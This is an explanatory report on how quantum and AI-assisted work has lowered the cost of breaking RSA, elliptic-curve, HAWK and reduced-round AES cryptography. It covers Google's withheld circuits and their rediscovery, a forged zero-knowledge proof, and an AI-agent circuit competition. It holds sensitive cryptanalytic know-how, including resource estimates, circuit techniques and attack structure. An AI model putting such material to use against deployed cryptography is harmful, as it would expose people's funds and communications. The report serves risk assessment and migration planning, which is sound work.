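| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | RSA-2048 | Cat qubits; one kind of error very rare | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 71,000 |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | 256-bit elliptic curve | As above | Up to 30,000 | 1 hour | Up to 1,250 |

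The last column is the number of qubits multiplied by the run time in days. The 2025 estimate is only slightly lower than the 2019 one on this measure, because the machine is a twentieth of the size but has to run for about twenty times as long. This is still progress for an attacker, because building a huge machine is harder than waiting a week.

### Why the numbers are hard to compare

Gidney's estimate of a million qubits is for breaking RSA-2048, while the 2026 estimate of 10,000 is for breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve, which is easier. *Quantum computers will not be that different* (2026) gives a requirement of about a billion Toffoli gates for RSA-2048 and about 100 million for the curve. The smallest neutral-atom designs for RSA-2048 use 11,000 to 14,000 atoms, and Chua reports a run time of 120 years for the slowest of them.

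Run time also affects what an attacker could do. A machine that takes three years to break a key might be worth using against a government's long-lived signing key but would be useless against ordinary web traffic. One that takes an hour could break 24 keys a day.

The hardware assumptions matter at least as much. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) also uses neutral atoms, but about 40 times as many as the smallest design for the same key. Its authors agree that LDPC codes could bring the total below 100,000, but they chose not to rely on them because, as of May 2026, nobody had demonstrated even the most basic logical operations on such codes. Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the teams' different assumptions.

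Cain and colleagues assume a round of checks every millisecond, but recent experiments on smaller systems took several milliseconds per round. The quantum physicist Maria Violaris told Chua that the smallest design mostly assumes capabilities that laboratories have already demonstrated separately, while the fast one depends on future inventions. Cain and the other eight authors hold shares in Oratomic, a start-up developing these machines. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) points out that nobody has demonstrated Alice & Bob's architecture, which uses cat qubits, at any scale.

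### Decoders, calibration and circuits

AI first made a measurable difference in decoding. The checks in an error-correcting code show only that some groups of qubits are inconsistent, so a program called a decoder has to work out which errors probably caused the pattern. The usual method, matching, pairs up the inconsistencies in the most likely way. Real chips also have more complicated faults, in which errors on neighbouring qubits occur together.

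AlphaQubit, a neural network that Google published in 2024, learns those error patterns. Its developers trained it first on simulated errors and then on data from Google's Sycamore chip. On the Sycamore data, it beat both matching and a more accurate but slower method, according to *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026). Its logical error rate was 2.90 per cent per round at distance 3 and 2.75 per cent at distance 5. The chip was so noisy that the larger code helped little, even with a good decoder.

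*Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) reports that, on another Google distance-5 code, each increase of two in the distance cut logical errors by a factor of 2.18 with AlphaQubit and 2.04 with matching. If that advantage held for larger codes, AlphaQubit would reach the same reliability with a distance about 8 or 9 per cent smaller. The machine would then need about 16 per cent fewer qubits, since their number grows with the square of the distance. That reduction is useful, but much smaller than the twentyfold reduction between 2019 and 2025. The 2.18 figure has an uncertainty of plus or minus 0.09, so the gain could also be much smaller.

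The first AlphaQubit was too slow to use during a calculation, because it took about 24 microseconds to decode each round of error checks and a superconducting chip produces a new round every microsecond. *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (Senior, Edlich and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, which takes less than a microsecond per round for surface codes up to distance 11 and is more accurate than the leading real-time decoders. Code-breaking designs need distances of 20 or more. *Learning to Decode in Parallel* (2026) tries to reach them by training a network to decode the stream of checks in separate windows, so that several processors can share the work. A decoder for a neutral-atom machine would have about a thousand times as long for each round, which makes the speed problem much easier.

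Calibration means tuning the signals that control each qubit. The right settings drift, and engineers normally have to stop the machine to correct them, which would seriously disrupt a calculation lasting months. In November 2025 Google researchers reported a system that used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to keep retuning a chip as it ran, based on the chip's own error checks. When they deliberately introduced drift, the system made the logical error rate about 3.5 times as stable. This improves existing hardware but does not reduce the amount of computation Shor's algorithm requires.

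Circuit optimisation does shrink the algorithm. Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor-Quantum, published in 2024, learns to remove resource-intensive gates by treating the task as a game. It beat earlier automatic methods on a set of standard arithmetic circuits. On the arithmetic used in Shor's algorithm, it only matched the best human designs, so there it mainly saved researchers' time.

AI agents have also begun to check the estimates. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes how they helped write a computer-checked proof that a quantum circuit of a stated size would factor an RSA-2048 key. The proof assumes a machine without noise, so it supports the count of logical qubits but not physical ones.

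### Codes found by language models

The clearest contribution of AI to a code-breaking estimate is in the neutral-atom design. Cain and colleagues mention it only in an appendix, where they credit four new error-correcting codes to an "LLM-assisted heuristic computer search". *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an article in TIME, gives more detail. Robert Huang, a member of the team, told TIME that their key algorithms had at first performed "about 1,000 times worse". He tried OpenEvolve, a free tool that runs a search loop like FunSearch's, and did not expect much. It went through thousands of ideas and combined earlier results in a way he considered new. He said that without it the team would probably have tried a few ideas and given up.

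The team spent months verifying the results. John Preskill, a quantum computing pioneer and another of the authors, said that people were still the main drivers of the research because they asked the right questions and guided the AI. Huang did not say what the factor of 1,000 measured, so it's hard to convert it into a number of qubits saved. But the new codes are central to the design. In the smallest version, the memory built on one of them uses 5,913 of the 9,739 atoms.

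Two other groups have published fuller accounts of the method. Both score a code by *kd*²/*n*, where *n* is the number of physical qubits that hold the data, *k* is the number of logical qubits and *d* is the distance. The ordinary surface code scores 1, and IBM's gross code, with *n* = 144, *k* = 12 and *d* = 12, scores 12.

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026), Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues at IBM had language models rewrite short programs that generate quantum error-correcting codes. The search screened about 200,000 candidates in 140 hours, for about $400 in model fees. It found 465 distinct codes, but none with 144 qubits scored higher than the gross code.

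Liu and Marquardt (2026), in *Large-Language-Model Discovery of Quantum LDPC Codes through Structured Concept Evolution*, did better with a broader family of codes and a newer model. Their best code encodes 121 logical qubits in 585 physical qubits at distance 24, for a score of 119. They knew of no published code of the same type and within the same size limits that scored as high, though other types score higher in some categories. The best model also beat every run of the same search that used random changes instead of a language model's suggestions, which is good evidence that the model did more than supply many guesses.

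Both groups had trouble with the scoring. The IBM search first converged on codes that stored many logical qubits but had a distance of only 2, too small to correct a single error. After 1.5 million trials, a standard estimation program had shown only that the distance of one such code was at most 14, while an exact calculation found the true value in under a second. Liu and Marquardt found that a code with distance 12 had fewer errors in simulation than their record-scoring code with distance 24.

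The neutral-atom estimate relies on code distances for which Cain and colleagues give only upper limits, obtained with the same kind of estimation program. Cruz-Benito and colleagues found that the program can overstate the distance of densely packed codes by up to 12 times, though they tested a different family of codes. Cain and colleagues also simulated their codes' error rates directly, and the results looked good. But no one can simulate the extremely low error rates that code-breaking requires, so they extrapolated using the estimated distances. If the true distances are smaller, the machine will need better atoms or more of them.

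AI seems to have had little or no part in most of the other estimates. People developed the methods behind the 2019 and 2025 savings, and the cat-qubit design largely combines parts from earlier papers. It is unclear whether AI helped Google find its March 2026 circuits.

### Chemistry and code-breaking share their tools

Decoders, error-correcting codes, calibration and the preparation of special states for Toffoli gates work the same way whether the qubits are running Shor's algorithm or simulating a molecule. Of the three main improvements in Gidney's 2025 estimate, only the arithmetic with remainders is specific to code-breaking. The other two would reduce the resources needed for any large quantum calculation.

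Code-breaking and chemistry also share methods for arithmetic and data handling. The table-lookup circuit in the neutral-atom design comes from a 2018 paper on simulating electrons. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* takes its lookup circuit and its layout for preparing special states from a study of FeMoco, the cluster of metal atoms that lets certain bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Chemists hope that simulating FeMoco will help them make fertiliser with less energy. AlphaTensor-Quantum's developers tested it on circuits for both chemistry and Shor's algorithm. A government that wanted to slow code-breaking but not chemistry could restrict little except the final circuits for attacking keys.

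The US government has instead restricted exports of quantum computers, which the Commerce Department added to its export control list in September 2024. Whether a computer needs a licence depends on its number of working qubits and its error rate. One with 34 to 99 qubits needs a licence if its two-qubit gates fail no more than once in 10,000 times. The threshold is once in 1,000 for 100 to 199 qubits and loosens in steps for larger machines. From 2,000 qubits up, the rule applies whatever the error rate. It also covers some components, such as control electronics and very cold refrigerators, and some related software and know-how. Exporters don't need a licence for countries with equivalent controls. Laboratories can generally share the know-how with foreign staff, but must report some cases.

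On this scale, Willow, with its 105 qubits, would need a licence only if its gates failed no more than once in 1,000 times. The 6,100 trapped atoms would probably be exempt, because the rule counts only qubits that are controlled, connected and working. Both results make sense if the aim is to restrict machines that can compute something. The error thresholds show that the drafters understood that the number of qubits alone is a poor measure of what a machine can do.

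The rule does not cover published research, however, and most of the reductions since 2019 in the resources needed to break encryption have appeared there. Cain and colleagues published the tables of numbers that define their new codes, so a laboratory in any country can use them. US officials have also generally not treated renting time on a computer over the internet as exporting the computer. The rule does not distinguish a buyer who wants to study catalysts from one who wants to read other people's messages, and the buyer's purpose would be hard to check.

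### When a code-breaking machine might arrive

As of late 2026, expert estimates of when a code-breaking quantum computer will exist range from 2027 to well after 2035. The earliest comes from a 2025 study, cited by Long and colleagues, which estimated that a 256-bit elliptic-curve key would be broken between 2027 and 2033 if hardware and error correction develop as it assumed. In a survey from the same year, cited by Ostrovsky, experts gave a 39 per cent chance of such a machine within ten years, so on their figures there will probably be none by 2035. They might give a higher figure now, because the survey predates the 2026 estimates.

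Companies that build the machines tend to be more optimistic. Dolev Bluvstein, a co-founder of Oratomic, called a fault-tolerant quantum computer by the end of the decade "plausible, although not guaranteed", according to Pasadena Now. Live Science reported that IBM planned a machine with 200 logical qubits by 2029 and one with 2,000 in 2033. Only the second would meet Google's estimate of roughly 1,200 logical qubits, and it would also have to run tens of millions of Toffoli gates without a fatal error.

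Aaronson, who has spent two decades criticising exaggerated claims about quantum computing, guessed that the March 2026 results had cut "maybe a year" from the wait for a code-breaking machine, though nobody knows how long that wait is. He would not rule out such a machine within three or four years. He thinks people with secrets to protect should assume that quantum computers will come early, even though people who promise useful applications should assume that they will come late.

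## Google's withheld quantum circuits and their rediscovery, March to September 2026

The smallest neutral-atom design relied on an estimate that Google published without the underlying circuits. Google Quantum AI and its co-authors instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing why. Outsiders soon began trying publicly to match the withheld circuits. The episode is therefore a natural experiment in withholding a dangerous result when anyone could use AI agents to try to rediscover it.

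### Nine minutes to a Bitcoin key

Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, described two circuits that run Shor's algorithm against the 256-bit elliptic curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. Earlier designs kept either the qubit count or the gate count low, but not both. A French design needed only about 1,100 logical qubits but more than 100 billion gates, while a 2023 design needed only 200 million gates but more than twice as many qubits as the French one.

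The team estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits would be enough on a superconducting machine with the error rates of today's best chips. The 2023 design would have needed about nine million.

The team also estimated how long an attack would take. The machine's control electronics take about 10 microseconds to react to a measurement, and the team added 5 microseconds for overhead. At 15 microseconds each, 70 million gates in sequence take about 18 minutes. Half of the calculation doesn't depend on the victim's key, so an attacker could do it in advance and finish about nine minutes after seeing the key.

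Nine minutes matters because a Bitcoin payment typically reveals the payer's public key and then waits, ten minutes on average, for the network to record it. An attacker who recovers the private key before then can redirect the money. If the network adds new records at random intervals averaging ten minutes, about 41 per cent of payments would still be unrecorded after nine. A slower machine could still attack the 1.7 million or so bitcoins whose public keys are permanently visible.

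### The case for keeping the circuits secret

Craig Gidney, who had published full details of his designs for breaking RSA, found the main improvement about a year before it became public. In his blog post of 1 June, *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls that he meant to publish the improvement too, but for the first time met objections. The concern was that the details might help attackers more than defenders if a code-breaking quantum computer arrived within a few years, because some companies, especially hardware makers, would not have replaced their vulnerable cryptography in time. Gidney put the chance of such an early arrival between 10 and 50 per cent.

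Withholding the whole result was also risky, because people who think an attack is harder than it is may delay replacing vulnerable cryptography. But publishing numbers without evidence would have looked unscientific, and Babbush and colleagues worried that unsupported alarm could itself damage a cryptocurrency, whose value depends partly on public confidence. The proof was a compromise that let them give evidence for their estimate of the resources the attack needs without publishing instructions for carrying it out.

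The Google team defended withholding the circuits as a form of coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a weakness gives others time to fix it before publishing the details. Ordinary software embargoes last a few months, but they often last longer when a flaw is hard to fix, and the team argued that this certainly applies to elliptic-curve cryptography. Babbush and Neven (2026) added in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google had consulted the US government, and urged other research teams to follow Google's example.

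Some cryptographers on a post-quantum cryptography mailing list were unconvinced. In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, Simon (2026) asked whether anyone independent had reviewed the attack and generally doubted claims with hidden details. Jeffrey Burdges replied that there was no real disclosure problem, because a well-resourced attacker can always hire people who will eventually reproduce such a result. He thought the proof was a clever way to attract attention and gain time for further papers.

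### Testing a secret circuit 9,024 times

An ordinary computer can simulate Google's circuits, unlike most large quantum circuits, because the team used only operations that it can follow for one input at a time. To test a circuit, the computer feeds it two points on the curve as plain numbers and checks whether it returns their sum.

If Google ran this test in private, outsiders would have to trust the result, but if they ran it themselves, they would see the circuit. The team avoided both problems by using a provable program, which runs on a simulated processor that produces a short mathematical certificate along with the program's output. Anyone can use the certificate to check that the program ran correctly, without seeing its private inputs. For example, if a program adds two secret numbers and publishes a total of 5, a valid certificate shows that somebody ran it on numbers that add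 up to 5, but not whether they were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

Google's program took the secret circuit as its private input. It first computed and published a digital fingerprint of the circuit, so that Google could not swap in another circuit later. It used the circuit's contents to generate 9,024 pseudo-random test inputs, simulated the circuit on each, and stopped if any answer was wrong. It also counted the qubits and the average number of Toffoli gates and checked them against the published limits.

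Because the tests come from the circuit itself, Google could not choose easy ones, and changing the circuit would have changed the tests. A circuit that gave wrong answers for 1 per cent of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with probability

0.99⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³⁰

or less than one in 10³⁹. Shor's algorithm works well enough if a small fraction of the additions go wrong, so a circuit that is nearly always right is good enough for an attacker.

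The proof covers a single point addition. For the circuit with fewer gates, the limits were 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates. Each of the 28 additions in the full attack also needs three lookups in a table of 2¹⁶ precomputed points, at a cost of one gate per entry. The total is

28 × (2,100,000 + 3 × 65,536) ≈ 64.3 million gates

which is within the 70 million that the team announced. Sixteen more qubits hold the position in the table and bring the number to 1,441. The proof does not extend to the figure of 500,000 physical qubits, which depends on separate assumptions about hardware and error correction.

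### A forged proof

About two weeks after the announcement, the security firm Trail of Bits produced a rival proof that passed Google's checks. According to the firm's *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, the proof certified a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. No such circuit can exist, because point addition involves multiplication, which the other gates can't do on their own.

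Keegan Ryan, who made the forgery, had found two errors in Google's program. The program didn't check that every instruction in a circuit was a permitted operation, so a malformed instruction could do the work of a Toffoli gate without adding to the count. The forged circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates. The program also let a gate use the same qubit as both input and output, which could reset the qubit to zero. A Toffoli gate in a real quantum computer can't do this because its operation must be reversible. The forged circuit could therefore skip the many operations normally needed to clear its scratch memory.

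Google fixed the errors, and Babbush and colleagues issued a corrected version on 15 April. The errors didn't affect their scientific claims, but until the correction, nobody could have told a forged proof from a real one by checking it. On 2 April the consultant Marin Ivezic had told Simon that a proof of this kind was arguably a stronger check than peer review. That is plausible for honest mistakes in the circuit, but only if the checking program is sound.

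Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs shift trust from scientific experts to programmers, compilers and cryptographers rather than removing the need for it. Ryan could find the errors only because Google had published the checking program with good documentation. The certificate also relies on elliptic curves, so a large enough quantum computer could forge one, as Babbush and colleagues note.

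### Two months to a rediscovery

On 1 June, Gidney congratulated André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria on being first to match the hidden circuits. Schrottenloher published the full design and code in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). His circuits use about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and roughly a tenth fewer Toffoli gates.

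| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

He also gave a version for curves over any prime of the same length, which needs more gates. Google's proof covered only the curve that Bitcoin uses.

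The hardest part of adding two points is division in arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number. If numbers wrap around at 7, for example, then 5 divided by 3 is 4, because 3 × 4 = 12, which is 5 more than 7. A circuit can find this answer with a version of Euclid's algorithm, which swaps, subtracts and halves a pair of numbers until they reach 1 and 0. Schrottenloher's method runs the algorithm on 7 and 3 and records each step, then repeats those steps on 0 and 5 to get the answer, 4.

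| Step | Recorded decision | First pair | Second pair, wrapping at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 7, 3 | 0, 5 |
| 1 | Swap, subtract, halve | 3, 2 | 5, 1 |
| 2 | Halve | 3, 1 | 5, 4 |
| 3 | Swap, subtract, halve | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |
| 4 | Subtract, halve | 1, 0 | **4**, 0 |

(To halve an odd number in the last column, one adds 7 first, so 1 becomes 4.)

A quantum circuit must keep a record of its decisions because every step has to be reversible. Earlier circuits carried extra numbers through the whole calculation alongside the shrinking pair. With the recording method, the circuit stores only the shrinking pair and a compact list of decisions, then replays the list directly on the number to be divided. This saves memory and several multiplications.

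Schrottenloher took the recording method from Google. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* that Google researchers had published the method in October 2025, in a paper on Decoded Quantum Interferometry, a quantum algorithm for optimisation problems. That algorithm is unrelated to breaking codes, but it also needs efficient multiplication. Gidney writes that the team knew anyone could expose the secret by reading its earlier papers and putting "two and two together". He had not expected the secret to last the year.

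### A public competition with AI agents

On 30 May, a day or two before Schrottenloher's paper appeared, the blockchain company Eigen Labs opened ECDSA.Fail, the competition to shrink a point-addition circuit. Long and colleagues report that more than 100 people took part in the first eight weeks, using AI coding agents from several companies, and that over 400 of their submissions improved on what came before. Each improvement became public immediately, so others could build on it.

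The score was *Q* × *T*, the number of logical qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates, and lower was better.

| Circuit | *Q* | *T* | *Q* × *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,715 | 3,960,753 | 10.75 billion |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2,100,000 | 2.99 billion |
| Best by 26 July | 1,151 | 1,299,453 | 1.50 billion |
| Later best | 1,321 | 952,707 | 1.26 billion |

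By 26 July the number of qubits had fallen to 42.4 per cent of the original and the number of gates to 32.8 per cent. The score, which is the product of the two, had therefore fallen by 86.1 per cent, to just under half of Google's score.

Some participants tried to use as few qubits as possible, however many gates that took. They got down to 825 by late July and later to 813. The 825-qubit circuit uses about 489 million Toffoli gates for one addition. At Google's 15 microseconds per gate, 28 of those additions would take about 57 hours, so this design would be too slow to intercept a payment but could still break a public key that stays visible. Ivezic (2026), in *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound*, reported that a circuit released in October uses only 893 qubits and stays within Google's limit on gates.

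The agents did most of the detailed work, writing code, running tests, tracing failures and trying variations, often in parallel and for long periods without supervision. Long and colleagues classified 400 of the accepted changes by their main technique. Sixty-one per cent removed or trimmed operations that contributed little or nothing to the answer, and only two replaced an algorithm. People chose which designs to pursue, noticed when the search had stalled, and sometimes told the agents to accept a worse score temporarily so they could rebuild a whole component.

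The largest reduction in qubits depended on human research. Participants had cut the circuit from 2,715 qubits to about 2,002 by packing the existing design more tightly. After Schrottenloher's paper came out, they adopted the recording method and reached 1,168. The agents had not connected the key idea to the problem themselves, although Google's paper containing it had been public for seven months. This is weak evidence about what the agents could do, because the competition was only days old, had few participants, and lacked good tools for searching the literature.

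Agents played a larger part in the later record, in which an agent-assisted workflow combined two main methods, both already published, in a new way. In an ordinary Euclidean step, the circuit compares two long numbers to decide whether to swap them. The new design updates the two numbers in turn and uses only their last two binary digits to decide whether to add or subtract. It needs more qubits but about a quarter fewer gates.

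### How far the comparison with Google holds

Halving Google's score is a smaller achievement than it sounds, because the competition set an easier task. It gave the circuit one of the two points as an ordinary known number. In the full attack, the circuit has to look that point up in a table while in superposition. Long and colleagues adapted the July winner to do this, which took 11 more qubits and about 30 per cent more gates. After an allowance for occasional errors, the adapted circuit scores 1.96 billion, about a third below Google's. They do not claim that it is strictly better, since the teams count some resources differently.

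Participants could also regenerate the tests until a flawed circuit passed. The competition used Google's method of generating 9,024 tests from the circuit itself, so changing a part of the file that had no effect on the calculation could produce a new set. When Long and colleagues tried the July winner on 100,000 fresh inputs, it failed on 0.192 per cent of them. A circuit with that error rate would pass a random set of 9,024 tests only about once in 34 million attempts.

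This hardly matters to an attacker. On a simple estimate, an error rate of 0.19 per cent in each of 28 additions would spoil about 5 per cent of runs, and the attacker could run the calculation again. Google's proof also allows repeated attempts to hide errors, but Google claimed only that its circuits are right at least 99 per cent of the time. Hiding an error rate above 1 per cent would take around 2¹³⁰ attempts.

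The score is also only a rough guide to the machine an attack would need, and nobody in the competition had assembled and tested the whole of Shor's algorithm. Long and colleagues stress these gaps in the part of their paper on responsible framing. They describe the work as a better understanding of one bottleneck, not an attack anyone could carry out, and say they published it to help people assess the risk and move to post-quantum cryptography in time.

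That is a better response to a charge of scaremongering than to Google's reason for secrecy. Google's circuits were also one component of an attack that no existing machine could run, and the team withheld them because a machine that could run it might be built before migration is complete. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both papers, and Gidney commented on drafts of the second, so the researchers were not two opposed camps.

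### Why the secret did not last

Gidney now thinks using zero-knowledge proofs this way was a mistake ("We should just publish openly"). He gives three general reasons to expect such secrecy to fail, apart from the clues in Google's own papers.

One is that announcing a secret attracts people to it. He thinks wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on a quantum computing problem by a hundred, because the field is so small. The ECDSA.Fail challenge, which he describes as a direct consequence of Google's paper, supports this view. But Schrottenloher, who uncovered the method, was already a specialist and had co-written the French design that needed only 1,100 qubits.

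Gidney also argues that knowing a solution exists can be half the work, because nobody has to wonder whether the search is hopeless. Google's paper also gave the number of qubits and gates and described the overall structure of the attack, which left the division as the obvious place to look. Even Ryan, who found quantum programming much harder than expected, worked out within two weeks that Google had probably avoided the roughly 512 extra qubits that earlier ways of making the division reversible needed. The timing fits Gidney's argument too. For five months after Google published the recording method, no outsider is on record as having used it for this purpose, but one had two months after the announcement. The announcement probably helped, though a single case can't prove that it made the difference.

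His last reason is coercion. A proof shows who has a secret without revealing the secret itself, and a government or criminal group could threaten those people or steal their files. Nothing in this episode tests the argument, which would be stronger once a code-breaking machine existed and the circuits had immediate value. The argument also applies to any public claim to hold a secret, with or without a proof.

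AI probably did not speed up the rediscovery of Google's circuits. Neither Gidney nor Ivezic credits AI with any part in Schrottenloher's work, and the competition's agents used his method only after he had published it. Someone would almost certainly have rediscovered the circuits anyway, since the main idea was already published and several groups were working on the same problem. A Chinese team had released its own qubit-saving design within days of Google's announcement. Google's lead lasted about a year, counting from Gidney's discovery in 2025, and was much shorter than GCHQ's lead in public-key cryptography.

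AI may well have shortened Google's technical lead. Once the method was public, people using agents cut the score to half of Google's in about eight weeks. Long and colleagues note that they had no comparison group working without agents, so nobody knows how long the same people would have taken without them. The next secret of this kind may be harder to keep, because the agents missed a link between two published areas of research, and better literature search tools could help them find such links.

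This case favored the critics of secrecy because Google had already published the most important clue. A result that doesn't closely resemble any published work might stay secret much longer, as differential cryptanalysis did for 16 years.

Zero-knowledge proofs may be more useful for ordinary software flaws. A company that needs three months to prepare a fix could show its customers that a flaw is serious without revealing how to exploit it, then publish the details once they have installed the fix. Trail of Bits recommends eventual disclosure of this kind because defenders need the details too. Replacing elliptic-curve cryptography takes much longer. Google's target for its migration is 2029, so two months of secrecy covered only a small part of the time defenders need.

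## AI models that attack ciphers directly, July to September 2026

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks found by its model Claude Mythos Preview, which only vetted organisations could use at the time. Both were designed for ordinary computers, whereas the agents that shrank Google's circuits were improving an attack that needs a quantum computer nobody has built.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude had already found programming mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries. A programming mistake affects one piece of software, and its maker can fix it with an update. The July results concern the algorithms themselves, and a flaw in an algorithm would affect every product that used it. One attack weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature system, and the other improved on the best previous attack against a cut-down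 version of AES. Neither attack put any system in use at risk.

### A hidden symmetry in HAWK

In 2022 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US cryptographic standards, asked cryptographers for more post-quantum signature systems. HAWK was an attractive candidate because it was fast, had small signatures (555 bytes) and needed only whole-number arithmetic. It reached the third round of evaluation in May 2026 as the only lattice scheme among nine candidates, according to The Hacker News (2026).

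HAWK uses the simplest lattice, the points whose coordinates are all whole numbers. The private key is a set of arrows that generates the lattice, and the public key gives only the arrows' lengths and the angles between them. In a two-dimensional example, the arrows might be (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results gives 5 for the first arrow with itself, 2 for the second with itself and 3 for the two together. Those three numbers are the public key. An attacker has to find two whole-number arrows that produce them. The mirror-image pair (1, 2) and (1, 1) would also work, because it can sign messages too. Trial and error is enough to solve this example, but HAWK-512, the smaller of the two sizes meant for real use, has 1,024 dimensions.

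A symmetry of a lattice is a movement that maps the lattice onto itself, as a quarter turn does to a square grid. HAWK's lattice has a huge number of symmetries, but someone who sees only the public key can describe just a small, known set of them. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, proved that knowing one more would let an attacker work in half as many dimensions, which would halve the number of security bits, but they knew of no way to find one. Pulles (2025), in *Hawk*, presented the result at NIST's conference that September.

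Mythos found the missing symmetry. HAWK does its arithmetic on lists of numbers that behave like polynomials, such as 4 + 3*x* − 2*x*² + *x*³. Reversing the sign of every odd power gives 4 − 3*x* − 2*x*² − *x*³. Adding or multiplying two polynomials and then reversing these signs gives the same result as reversing the signs first. The attack compares the private key with a sign-reversed copy. The attacker can't make this comparison directly, but Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, prove that its result satisfies equations anyone can work out from the public key. The result is also one of the shortest vectors in a new lattice with half as many dimensions, so a search for short vectors will find it. It supplies the missing symmetry, which lets the attacker recover the private key or an equivalent one.

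Anthropic reports that the work needed to break HAWK-256, a small practice target that HAWK's designers provided for attackers, fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Straznickas and Weis put the old figure at 2⁶², which makes the factor about 17 million. They recovered the keys in a few hours on one 96-core server and checked them with HAWK's own software.

The larger sizes of HAWK remain impractical to break because the work still grows exponentially with the size of the key. For HAWK-512, the proven amount of work fell from 2¹⁵⁰ elementary logic operations to 2¹⁰⁸, which would take ten million years at a billion billion operations a second. For HAWK-1024, it fell from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸². HAWK-512 may be easier to break than this suggests. A less cautious estimate in the same paper is about 2⁸¹ operations, which would take less than a month at the same speed. That estimate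 leaves out the work of moving data in and out of memory, which is substantial in this kind of search, and nobody has reported an attempt.

Doubling the key size would restore the lost security, but it would also remove most of the reasons for choosing HAWK. Anthropic had told the designers about the attack in June. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a cryptographer confirmed the attack within about five hours of its posting on NIST's public mailing list, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the posting. The attack is specific to HAWK and doesn't affect ML-KEM, ML-DSA or lattice cryptography in general.

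The discovery took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for the model. The person supervising the work knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography, and mostly gave advice on keeping track of ideas and choosing software. Several copies of Mythos worked together. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another made it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

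### Seven rounds of AES out of ten

AES with a 128-bit key scrambles a 16-byte block of data by repeating nearly the same step, called a round, ten times. Cryptanalysts are far from breaking all ten rounds, so they study versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin is left. According to *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), the best earlier attacks required roughly 2¹⁶ operations for five rounds, 2⁴⁰ for six and 2¹⁰⁰ for seven.

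Mythos improved a seven-round attack from 2013. The attacker first gets someone who holds the key to encrypt a great many messages of the attacker's choice, called "chosen plaintexts". The attacker also builds a table of the patterns that the middle four rounds can produce. Guessing nine bytes of key material lets the attacker undo the outer rounds and see the pattern in the middle. If that pattern is in the table, the guess is probably right.

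Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, explain how Mythos avoided guessing one of the nine bytes. As a rough analogy, suppose an unknown byte stretches and shifts a list of numbers, turning 3, 5 and 11 into 13, 17 and 29. In both lists, the gap between the first two numbers is a quarter of the gap between the first and last. A fingerprint made from such ratios is the same whatever the byte was, so the attacker can look it up without knowing the byte. A similar trick works on AES because one of its steps has enough algebraic structure. Mythos named this trick the Möbius Bridge.

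A byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker has 256 times fewer guesses to make. At first, computing the fingerprints cancelled out this saving, but Mythos then found ways to compute them in far fewer steps. The attack's total work fell from 2⁹⁹ operations to between 2⁸⁹·³ and 2⁹¹·⁴, depending on the counting method, which makes it 200 to 800 times faster.

That figure leaves out the 2¹⁰⁵ chosen plaintexts that the attack still needs. A machine doing a billion billion encryptions a second would take about 1.3 million years to produce them. The part that Mythos sped up would take between 24 and 104 years on the same machine. Nasr and Carlini also give a version that balances messages, computing and memory. It lowers the largest of the three requirements from 2⁹⁹ to 2⁹⁶·³, a factor of about 6.5. I think that is the fairer measure of progress, since an attacker has to meet all three.

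Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote on his blog Cryptography Engineering that the HAWK and AES results were "very different in quality". He thought the HAWK attack was important because HAWK had a real chance of becoming a standard and the attack produced working code, although it needed no fundamentally new mathematics. He found the AES result much less interesting and wasn't sure that an attack nobody can run would really be faster than the 2013 attack. Nasr and Carlini had tried to answer that doubt by timing the main parts of both attacks on the same computer. The new attack was about 360 times faster than the 2013 attack as published, and about 115 times faster once they gave the old attack the same programming improvements.

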